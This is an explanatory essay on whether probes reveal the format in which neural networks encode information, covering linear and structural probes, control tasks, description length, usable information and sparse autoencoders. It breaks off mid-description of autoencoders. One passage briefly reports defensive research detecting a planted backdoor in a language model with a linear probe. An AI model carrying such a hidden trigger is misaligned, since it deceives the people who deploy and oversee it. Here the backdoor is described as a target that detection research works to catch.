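# Whether probes can show the format in which a neural network encodes its inputs

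## What a representational format is, and what a probe measures

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. A language model computes one activation per layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An activation is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In a large language model, the space has thousands of dimensions.

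Anyone who runs a neural network can read its activations, but it is harder to tell what they represent, because they are learned in training and no engineer assigned them a meaning. One standard tool for working this out is the probe, a separate model that predicts some property of the input from the activation. A researcher picks a property, called the target variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and labels a set of sentences with it. She runs the frozen network on them, saves the activations from one layer, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Neuroscientists call the same procedure decoding, and they had applied it to brain recordings for more than a decade before it became common in machine learning.

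A high score shows at least that a probe of this kind can extract the property from the network. Researchers dispute whether it also shows how the network encodes the property.

### Content and format

The content of an activation is what it carries information about, such as the number of a noun or the colour of a disc on a board square. Its format is the way that information is arranged in the vector. Marr (1982) explained the difference with numerals in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. All three have the same content, but their formats make different facts easy to extract. The Arabic numeral makes it explicit that the number consists of three tens and seven ones, and the binary numeral does the same for powers of two. Powers of ten are therefore easy to recognise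 in Arabic numerals and hard to recognise in binary, while the reverse is true of powers of two. Multiplication is manageable in both but much harder in Roman numerals.

The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", whereas Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word for internal states that stand for something else. "Feature" is even more ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects passages from two influential papers in which a feature is sometimes a property of the input (a dog's snout, the colour red) and sometimes something inside the network (a neuron, a direction). Philosophers avoid this confusion by separating content from its vehicle, the internal state that carries it.

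They agree less about what format consists in. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, sort the existing accounts by whether they tie format to the kind of content, to properties of the vehicle, or to the mapping between vehicle and content. On their own account, format depends on which values the vehicle's parts can take and how the value of one part constrains the others. Differences count only if the rest of the system responds to them. The voltage in a digital chip varies continuously, but the circuits respond to just two ranges of it, so the format has only two values. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, applies a similar test to neural networks, where a medium may vary along many dimensions while the operations on it are sensitive to only some of them. He also expects a single network to contain several formats at once. If format depends on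 what the rest of the system responds to, and for interpretability this view seems hard to avoid, then the activations alone do not determine the format. It also depends on the layers that receive them, which do not include the probe.

### Presence, format and use

A successful probe can lead people to conclude that the information is present in the activation, that it has a certain layout there, and that the network uses it in that layout. Each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

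Presence is the weakest of them. It requires only that the activation vary with the property in a way that some function, however complex, could detect. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the retina as the classic example. The retina's output carries the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the general reason why presence is so easy to satisfy. When each layer depends only on the one before, no layer can add information about the input, so anything a decoder finds in a late layer, some decoder could also have found in an earlier one.

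Claims about format require more evidence. Researchers usually test them with a linear probe, reasoning that the next layer (or the next neuron in a brain) also begins with a weighted sum and so could extract the property in one step. Baker and colleagues point out that this test combines two hypotheses, one about which information matters and another about which format the rest of the system can use. If the test fails, either hypothesis may be wrong. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) notes that even successful decoding does not specify the format beyond linear decodability, or what other information the same activity contains.

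A network uses the information in an internal state only if that state affects what the network does. A state can hold exactly the information a task needs, in an easily decodable form, and still have no such effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats an ordinary probe as a method that identifies only what is decodable. A probe becomes a tool for studying mechanism when the researcher uses the direction it found to intervene on the network.

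### One hundred numbers in three encodings

A small example makes the gap between presence and format exact. Suppose a network receives a whole number n from 0 to 99 and one of its layers has to pass the number on. Three possible encodings are:

- A magnitude code. The activation has one coordinate, and its value is n.
- A digit code. The activation has twenty coordinates, ten for the tens digit and ten for the units digit. All are zero except for a 1 in the right place in each group of ten (engineers call such a group "one-hot").
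- A circle code. The activation has two coordinates, cos(2πn/100) and sin(2πn/100), so that the numbers sit evenly round a circle like the minutes on a clock face, with 99 next to 0.

All three codes give each number its own activation, so with exact arithmetic they keep all the information about n, which is roughly 6.6 bits if the numbers are equally common. We can fit a linear probe for the value of n to each code, using all hundred numbers.

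On the magnitude code the probe needs a single weight of 1. On the digit code it puts weights 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 on the tens coordinates and 0 to 9 on the units coordinates, which gives 30 + 7 for thirty-seven. Both probes are exact. On the circle code no exact linear probe exists, because no weighted sum of a cosine and a sine climbs steadily all the way round the circle. The best one, by least squares, is

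predicted n = 49.5 − cos(2πn/100) − 31.8 sin(2πn/100).

The probe predicts 27 for 37. Its predictions for 0 and 99 are close, at 48.5 and 50.5, because these numbers are neighbours on the circle. Its R², the share of the variance in n that it accounts for, is 0.61.

A second linear probe predicts whether the last digit is odd. On the digit code, it adds up the units coordinates for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and is right every time. On the magnitude code, it can only place a cut-off on the number line. Because odd and even numbers alternate, the best cut-off (calling 0 even and everything above it odd) gets 51 of the 100 numbers right. On the circle, a linear cut-off is a straight line that divides the numbers into two arcs, and the best one also gets 51 right.

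| Encoding | Activation for 37 | Linear probe for the value (R²) | Linear probe for an odd last digit (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | (37) | 1 | 51% at best |
| Two one-hot digits | twenty coordinates, with a 1 at "tens 3" and at "units 7" | 1 | 100% |
| Circle of period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | 0.61 | 51% at best |

A perfect score on the value probe alone would not show whether the layer encodes a magnitude or a pair of digits. On the circle code, the odd-digit probe would perform at chance, and a researcher who ran only that probe might wrongly report that the layer had lost the property. The circle code fixes n, so it also fixes (1 − cos πn)/2, which is 1 for every odd number and 0 for every even one. The information is all there, but a linear probe cannot extract it. The R² of 0.61 is perhaps the most misleading entry in the table, because in a real experiment, with noise and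 thousands of dimensions, it would look like a linear encoding that the network had learned imperfectly.

Running both probes distinguishes the three codes from one another, but it doesn't distinguish the digit code from every alternative. One such alternative gives each of the hundred numbers its own coordinate, which makes every target linearly decodable. Another has only two coordinates, one for n and one for whether n is odd. Linear probes also can't detect whether single neurons stand for single digits. An invertible linear map can mix the digit code's coordinates so that each digit is spread over all twenty. For every linear probe on the original code, there is then a probe on the mixed code with identical predictions, and the same holds for any other code. The difference may still matter to the system, because Baker and colleagues note that connections in the brain are sparse, so a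 rotated copy of a pattern need not be as usable as the original.

The claim that the codes are equally informative also depends on exact arithmetic. In the magnitude code, a little noise makes 37 hard to distinguish from 36 and 38, which obscures whether the number is odd but barely changes its value. In the digit code, a little noise has no effect, but noise large enough to change the tens digit can turn 37 into 77. Formats therefore differ in the errors that noise causes, as well as in which properties are easy to read from them.

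### The candidate formats and the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have proposed several formats for real networks. The simplest gives each feature its own neuron. A looser version represents each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the feature is stronger the further the activation extends in that direction. The well-known early evidence for directions came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single vector separated male from female. A feature can also occupy several dimensions, as a flat subspace or as a curve such as a circle or spiral. Or the length of the vector can encode the feature while its direction stays the same.

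The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues that stated it in this form. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The claim is ambiguous, and a later essay by Smith distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

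One sound counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and Lee and colleagues list several. Some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and small recurrent networks have stored a token's position in concentric shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, but says that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. The circles are slightly weaker evidence than they seem. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles of months can arise when a network compresses and reconstructs features that each have a single direction of their own. Nobody can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a feature offered as a counterexample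 is not one of the "some".

"Linear" has more than one meaning here. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes the idea that a feature lies along one direction from the stricter mathematical idea that adding two features means adding their vectors and scaling a feature means scaling its vector. The circle code partly satisfies the looser idea, because its first coordinate lies along a direction, although the value stored there is a cosine. It fails the stricter one, because doubling the activation for 20 gives a point off the circle that encodes no number, rather than the activation for 40.

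*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the assumption of linear representation, that each feature contributes its own vector to the activation, from the assumption of linear accessibility, that a linear probe can recover each feature. A probe can recover a feature without error even when its weights point in a different direction from the feature's vector, so its accuracy doesn't show that the two match. For example, if "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1), a probe that recovers "cat" without interference from "happy" has weights (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector.

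Lee and colleagues want to make the hypothesis testable by tying it to one model, one location in it, one feature, one distribution of data and one tolerance for error. They count a feature as linearly represented if some linear probe keeps its average error within the tolerance. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test. This definition is more precise than a slogan, but it settles the question of format by equating linear representation with linear decodability. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) lists that as one of several formulations. Under the new definition, the magnitude code and the digit code both represent n linearly, and so does the circle if the tolerance allows 40 per cent of the variance to be left unexplained.

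### Where a researcher's assumptions enter

The number example shows two of the ways an investigator's choices affect what a probe appears to show. One is the choice of target variable. The magnitude code looks linear when the target is the number's value, but seems to contain no information when the target is whether the number is odd. Researchers had this problem with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, whose encoding of the board seemed non-linear until they changed the labels.

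The result also depends on which functions the probe can compute. If it can compute an angle, it can recover n exactly from the circle code. If it can compute any function, the three codes become indistinguishable, and the researcher learns only that n is present, not its format.

Methods that look for features without labels don't need a chosen target, but their training objective is the third way a researcher's assumptions can affect the result. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. The ranking depends on how length is measured, so rescaling one coordinate may change which direction comes first. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations using few active units. Given the circle code, it might well return units that each cover one stretch of the circle, and a reader of its output would then see a handful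 of separate features where the layer has one continuous variable.

### Harding's criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria that should be met before a researcher says that part of a network represents a property. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation presupposes that the model represents parts of speech, which is the kind of claim the criteria are for.

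Information requires the activations to carry information about the property. A successful probe establishes this, because a low prediction error guarantees a certain amount of shared information between activation and property. Use requires the system to use that information to perform its task, so removing only the information about parts of speech from the activation should make the output worse. Misrepresentation requires that the activation can represent the property incorrectly, so shifting it towards "noun" in the waltzes sentence should improve the model's judgement. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can share and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

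Format is not one of them, but the test for Use depends on it. To remove information "as the rest of the network decodes it", a researcher needs to know how the rest of the network decodes it, which nobody knows at the outset. Harding therefore uses probes to stand in for the later layers. The intervention must reduce the certainty of every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for what those layers do. If the later part of the network is linear, for instance, only linear probes qualify. She leaves open which probes qualify in general, so a researcher who wants to test whether a network uses a property must first take a view of the property's format.

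## The case for trained probes, and the dispute over how powerful they should be

Harding's test needs probes that can stand in for a network's later layers, and researchers usually choose linear ones. Alain and Bengio (2016) made an early argument for linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks. No layer can add information about the picture, yet the right answer became easier to predict with depth. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probe's error was 99 per cent on the raw pixels, 94 per cent after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last, and it fell at almost every step between.

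They explain that a network rearranges information into a form that its last layer, a linear classifier, can use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as hexadecimal digits. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. A linear probe measures how far the rearrangement has progressed, because it performs the same operation as the last layer. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and a poor score is unlikely to result from an unlucky training run.

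### What the next layer can read

Alain and Bengio argued from the last layer only. The broader argument covers every layer, since each one begins with weighted sums. If no weighted sum of the activation can recover the property, the network needs more units or more layers to compute it. On this argument, researchers prefer linear probes because they match the network's first operation on the activation, as well as for their simplicity.

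*Probing artificial neural networks* objects that most steps from one layer to the next, taken as a whole, are non-linear. This matters most when a linear probe fails, because the next layer may still be able to extract the property the probe missed. In the magnitude code from the number example, a linear probe can't tell odd numbers from even ones, but one ordinary layer with about a hundred units could, by changing the slope of its output at each whole number.

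Researchers can also read too much into a probe's success. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) starts from the usual definition, on which a feature is linearly represented if a flat boundary separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it, however small the gap between the two groups. Two features can both meet this definition even though no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard small non-linear network, can turn the activation into one from which a linear probe could read "both" and "either". A stricter definition requires the probe's output to stay within a fixed error of the feature's true value, and features that meet it are much easier to combine. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher who claims that the next layer can use a feature should also report how wide the gap is.

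The dispute over how powerful a probe should be concerns people who want to infer something about the network from the probe's score. It doesn't affect probes used only as detectors, which work as long as the information is present and easy to reach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear detector picked out the triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that it had a more than 99 per cent chance of scoring a random triggered input above a random untriggered one.

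### A probe for trees

The structural probe is the best-known attempt to test for a richer layout than a single direction. Hewitt and Manning introduced it in 2019, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, to test whether language models encode whole grammatical trees. In a dependency tree, a link joins each word to the word it depends on. "Dogs chase cats" has two links, one from each noun to the verb. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" is one link from "chase" and two from "cats".

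The probe is a single matrix B, which maps each word's activation h into a space that usually has fewer dimensions. The squared distance in that space serves as the prediction of tree distance:

predicted distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Hewitt and Manning trained B on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English newspaper sentences that linguists have parsed, to make the predicted distances match those in the trees as closely as possible. For new sentences, they built the tree that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance and compared it with the linguists' tree. On activations from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the probe recovered roughly four in five of the links, compared with about three in five for a baseline with untrained layers. A second probe used the squared length ‖Bh‖² to predict a word's depth in the tree.

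The hypothesis depends largely on squaring the distances, because ordinary distances cannot represent even some simple trees. Suppose that a verb has three dependents, each one link from the verb and two links from the others. Ordinary distances cannot match these link counts in any number of dimensions. Two points at distance 1 from the verb and distance 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all lie opposite one another. Squared distances can match the counts if the verb sits at the origin and its dependents lie one unit along three perpendicular axes, since the squared distance between any two dependents is then 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction works for every tree if each link gets its own axis, so a sentence of 25 words, with 24 links, fits exactly into 24 dimensions.

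Squared Euclidean distance is therefore an assumed format, in which every grammatical link is a step at right angles to all the others. The formula fixes this before training, and the data only determine B. *Probing artificial neural networks* argues more generally that the form of the probe is the hypothesis about structure, and that a simple form makes the finding more interesting. A good score supports the hypothesis, but how strongly depends on how well other geometries do on the same activations.

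At least two rivals have done better. White and colleagues, in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, from 2021, kept the matrix B and the number of parameters but changed how the probe computes distance. Their most successful version used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

predicted distance = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. This distance grows for words that are close together and levels off for words that are far apart. With some regularisation, it beat the original probe in all six languages they tried, and they concluded that the network encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

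That conclusion seems too quick. For any given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the squared distance rises, so the two formulas rank the word pairs in the same order. The tree with the smallest total distance depends only on that order, so the original formula would recover the same tree as the RBF probe if it used the same B. The RBF probe must therefore recover trees better because training led it to a better B, not because it can express a layout that the Euclidean probe cannot.

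*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, also from 2021, maps the activations into a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work that built hyperbolic word embeddings because they capture tree-like hierarchies in fewer dimensions than flat space does. The hyperbolic probe recovered trees better than the Euclidean one, from which Chen and colleagues concluded only that the geometry of BERT's syntax may not be Euclidean. But hyperbolic space suits trees whether or not a neural network stores them that way, so part of the improvement could come from the fit between the probe and its target. Results from both the Euclidean and RBF probes support the simpler claim that a linear map of the activations exposes a good deal of the tree, and the evidence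 for that is much firmer than the evidence for any particular geometry.

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labels, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than what the network encodes. The Stanford NLP Group article *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates the problem with an invented language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network assigns each word one of two symbols, which roughly match the parts of speech but don't separate R from S. If the activation also reveals which word it came from, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and score as if the network had distinguished them. The article adds that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images because a network trained on its pictures can do so.

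Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. Train the probe on the real task, labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags.
2. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. "Dog" might always count as an adverb.
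3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the random tags.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No network can have learned the random tags in advance, so the probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise the word's tag. For words that don't occur in its training data, it can do no better than chance.

Hewitt and Liang ran the procedure on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. The probes with hidden layers are MLPs.

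| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probes gained a tenth of a point in accuracy on the real task and over twenty points on the meaningless task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way of restraining a probe, but it did not reliably help. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did help, and accuracy on the real task barely fell.

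Their second task, predicting which word each word depends on, gives weaker support for simple probes. The control randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which multiplies two activations together through a matrix, scored 89.0 per cent on the real task and 82.4 on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and slightly higher, 93.0, on the control. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, the best non-linear probe was still more accurate than the bilinear one, by 92.8 to 91.0. They inferred that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about syntax trees, and acknowledged that researchers may sometimes want a non-linear probe.

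Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the first layer just makes the word easier to recognise, which helps with tagging. The Stanford article says that this only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better.

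Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gave all the activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. Against this second control, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity, with mean AUROC gains of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes therefore pick up more than position, but they could still rely on shortcuts the researchers didn't think of, because a control task rules out only the shortcut it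 imitates.

### Counting the effort

Selectivity compares two accuracies, but Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one found an obvious pattern and the other learned a long list of exceptions. Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it takes to send someone the labels.

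Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block with no model at all, which costs log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the second block, so labels to which the probe gave a high probability cost few bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, called the online codelength, is

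L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ of them, and the sum runs over all blocks after the first. In Voita and Titov's experiments the blocks ended at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 per cent of the data and so on up to the whole. A probe that learns from few examples compresses the later blocks well, so a clear pattern gives a short code.

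The difference between accuracy and codelength is clearest on ELMo's lowest layer, which encodes words without their context. A probe with two hidden layers tagged 93.7 per cent of words correctly with the real tags and 96.3 per cent with the random ones, so by accuracy alone the layer appears to encode random tags better than grammatical ones. But the codelength is shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. On the next layer the codelengths are 96 and 515 kilobits, or roughly 0.1 and 0.55 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits per word with no model. Across ten sizes of probe on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but codelength was never shorter for them.

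Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which includes the probe's weights in the code length and removes units that don't shorten the code overall. For ELMo's first contextual layer, the probes started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes largely agree on which layers and which labels are easier, which suggests that the same regularity in the data allows a probe to learn from few examples and to be small.

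In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues proposed measuring a probe's accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity, measured for example by the size of its weights or by how well it can fit shuffled labels. The probes that no other probe beats on both counts form a frontier, and a layer does well if the area under its frontier is large. By this measure fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, sometimes outperformed BERT on simple labelling tasks. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the tasks were too easy and recommended full parsing instead. *Probing artificial neural networks* objects that no single trade-off between accuracy and complexity can suit every research goal.

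### Do capacity controls test format?

The number codes from the previous section show what these controls can and can't detect. Each of the hundred numbers stands in for a word, and its value is the real target. The control shuffles the hundred values at random among the numbers and fits a new linear probe. Averaged over many shuffles, the new probe's R² equals the number of independent directions in which the code varies, divided by 99.

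| Encoding | R² for the real value | Average R² for shuffled values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Two one-hot digits | 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Circle of period 100 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| One coordinate per number | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The control shows that the probe works as a lookup table on the last code. The magnitude code and the digit code both pass, although their formats are quite different. The magnitude code scores 0.99 and the digit code 0.82 only because they have different numbers of directions. Adding 17 coordinates with arbitrary fixed values for each number to the magnitude code lowers its score to 0.82.

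The same linear probe produced every row, so a low score can come from the layer as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that, instead of training a classifier, trains a prompt to make the language model itself name the part of speech. Its accuracy on random tags was 74.48 per cent, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it appear to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the premise that success on a control task depends on the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn the task from any activations.

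Description length comes closer to measuring format. Two examples determine a linear probe for the value on the magnitude code, but the digit code requires at least 19 because the probe has to learn a weight for every digit. The magnitude code therefore gives a shorter description of the value, but the digit code gives the shorter one when the target is whether the number is odd. Description length thus measures how well a layout suits a particular target and kind of probe. Voita and Titov report stable results across probes of different sizes with one or two hidden layers, but a different kind of probe might rank the layers differently.

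Capacity controls work as intended to detect when a probe has memorised its answers, but they don't show which of several learnable layouts the network has.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of restraining the probe at all. If researchers want to know how much information an activation R carries about a target T, they say, the natural quantity is the mutual information

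I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the target in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's average loss in bits is never smaller than it. So H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, asking whether the network encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task sets up a false choice, because learning the task from the activations is the same thing as finding the information there. Restricting the probe just makes the estimate worse.

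The argument then turns against probing itself. Assume that a network never gives the same activation to two different words in context. This is plausible in principle, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. Someone with the activations could then reconstruct the sentence S exactly. By the data-processing inequality, which states that processing can't add information, we have

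I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S),

where the second step holds because reconstructing the sentence is also a form of processing. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would tell us how much a sentence reveals about its own grammar and nothing about BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues then measured how much more information their strongest probes could extract from a multilingual BERT than from fastText's fixed word vectors. For the type of grammatical link between two words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, but by at most 12.2 per cent of the total uncertainty. For parts of speech, it was ahead in only five, by at most 8.8 per cent, and behind in the other six. Falling behind should be impossible in theory, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. They attribute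 the negative results to limited training data. If so, even a deliberately powerful probe measures what it can learn from a finite sample, which is already a kind of ease of extraction. The theorem also ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and the number codes showed how much a little noise can matter.

Pimentel and colleagues' criticism of control tasks is more practical. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained weights, so rewarding selectivity means rewarding probes that are bad at memorising. Memorising is part of knowing a language, since there is no other way to learn most words. In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, the non-linear probe often mistook singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining cues in ways that don't reflect how the network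 represents the words. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the non-linear probe was more accurate overall, so the linear one must mislead more often.

Both readings make sense, because they answer different questions. A researcher who asks whether the information is present should use the strongest probe available, and I find no good reply to Pimentel and colleagues on that point. Their argument doesn't help with questions about format, because an invertible change of format leaves mutual information unchanged. They accept that simple probes may show whether later layers can easily use the information, and they urge the field to define ease of extraction properly. They point out that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

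### Usable information and the network's own components

Pimentel and colleagues mention one possible definition in a footnote. Xu and colleagues had proposed it in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. It replaces the ideal observer in mutual information with one who is limited to a chosen family of predictors, V:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss a predictor in V can achieve when it sees the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest without the activation. If V contains every function, the usable information, H_V(T) − H_V(T | R), equals the ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the activation can increase the usable information, although it can never increase the mutual information.

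Suppose that one layer holds a number from 0 to 99 in the magnitude code and the next converts it to the digit code. Both layers carry one bit of information about whether the number is odd, but the information a linear predictor can use rises from practically zero in the first layer to one bit in the second. This is a simple case of Alain and Bengio's puzzle, and the definition of usable information shows why it isn't a paradox.

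The two camps disagree about how large the family V should be. People who use linear probes choose a small one, while Pimentel and colleagues choose the largest possible. Neither choice follows from the definition. Researchers have to name the family whenever they make a claim about usable information, because changing it can often change which layer looks best.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues propose a way to settle how powerful a probe should be. They argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as a component to estimate how much information that component could extract from the activations it receives. They applied this to the attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one word draw on information from others. A head scores each pair of words and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Their probe does the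 same, but they trained it to pick out grammatical links. It recovered most of the syntax tree from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They left open whether the models use that information.

Taking the probe's form from the network's architecture improves on choosing a linear probe out of habit, because the objection that real layers are not linear no longer applies. It also fits the view that format depends on what the rest of the system responds to, since layouts count as the same if no component with that form can distinguish them.

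A researcher still has to choose which part of the network to copy, because every later layer in a transformer can use a given activation. The probe could copy one attention head, all the heads in the next layer, the MLP that follows them or everything up to the output. A larger part can compute more functions. If it can compute almost anything, the result approaches plain mutual information, which makes every layer look alike by Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. *Probing via Prompting* lies towards that extreme because it uses the whole language model as the probe.

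The probe also copies only the component's form. Its weights come from training on trees that linguists drew, while the heads in BERT got theirs from predicting missing words. A new head might learn to read trees from a layout that none of BERT's own heads can read, and it would score just as well. A probe chosen on this principle therefore measures what a component of that type could extract after suitable training. To find out what the existing components do extract, a researcher has to examine their weights, or change the activation and see how the network responds.

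## The case for finding features without labels, and what those methods assume

A probe can find only properties that somebody has labelled, so it misses any that nobody thought of. Methods without labels use only the activations. The researcher looks for a set of recurring parts that combine to rebuild the activations, and only afterwards checks what makes each part active. If a part responds to one recognisable thing, labels can't have caused that.

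The idea had an early success in neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how, in 1996, Olshausen and Field broke natural images down into patterns, with only a few active in each image. Their procedure used no information about cells, yet the patterns matched the responses of cells in the visual cortex surprisingly well.

Methods that don't use labels can find things that researchers would be unlikely to think of labelling. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates why an early version of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its label-free method repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model switched language. The researchers then found the likely cause, training examples in which someone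 had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Even without labels, the researcher has to decide what counts as a part, how parts combine and how many can be active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most widely used of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has many more features than its activations have dimensions, with only a few features present at a time. Researchers train an SAE on activations from one place in the network. It works as follows:

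1. The encoder takes an activation h and computes z = σ(Wh + b). This gives one number for each of a large set of units, called latents. There are usually many times more latents than the activation has coordinates.
2. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.
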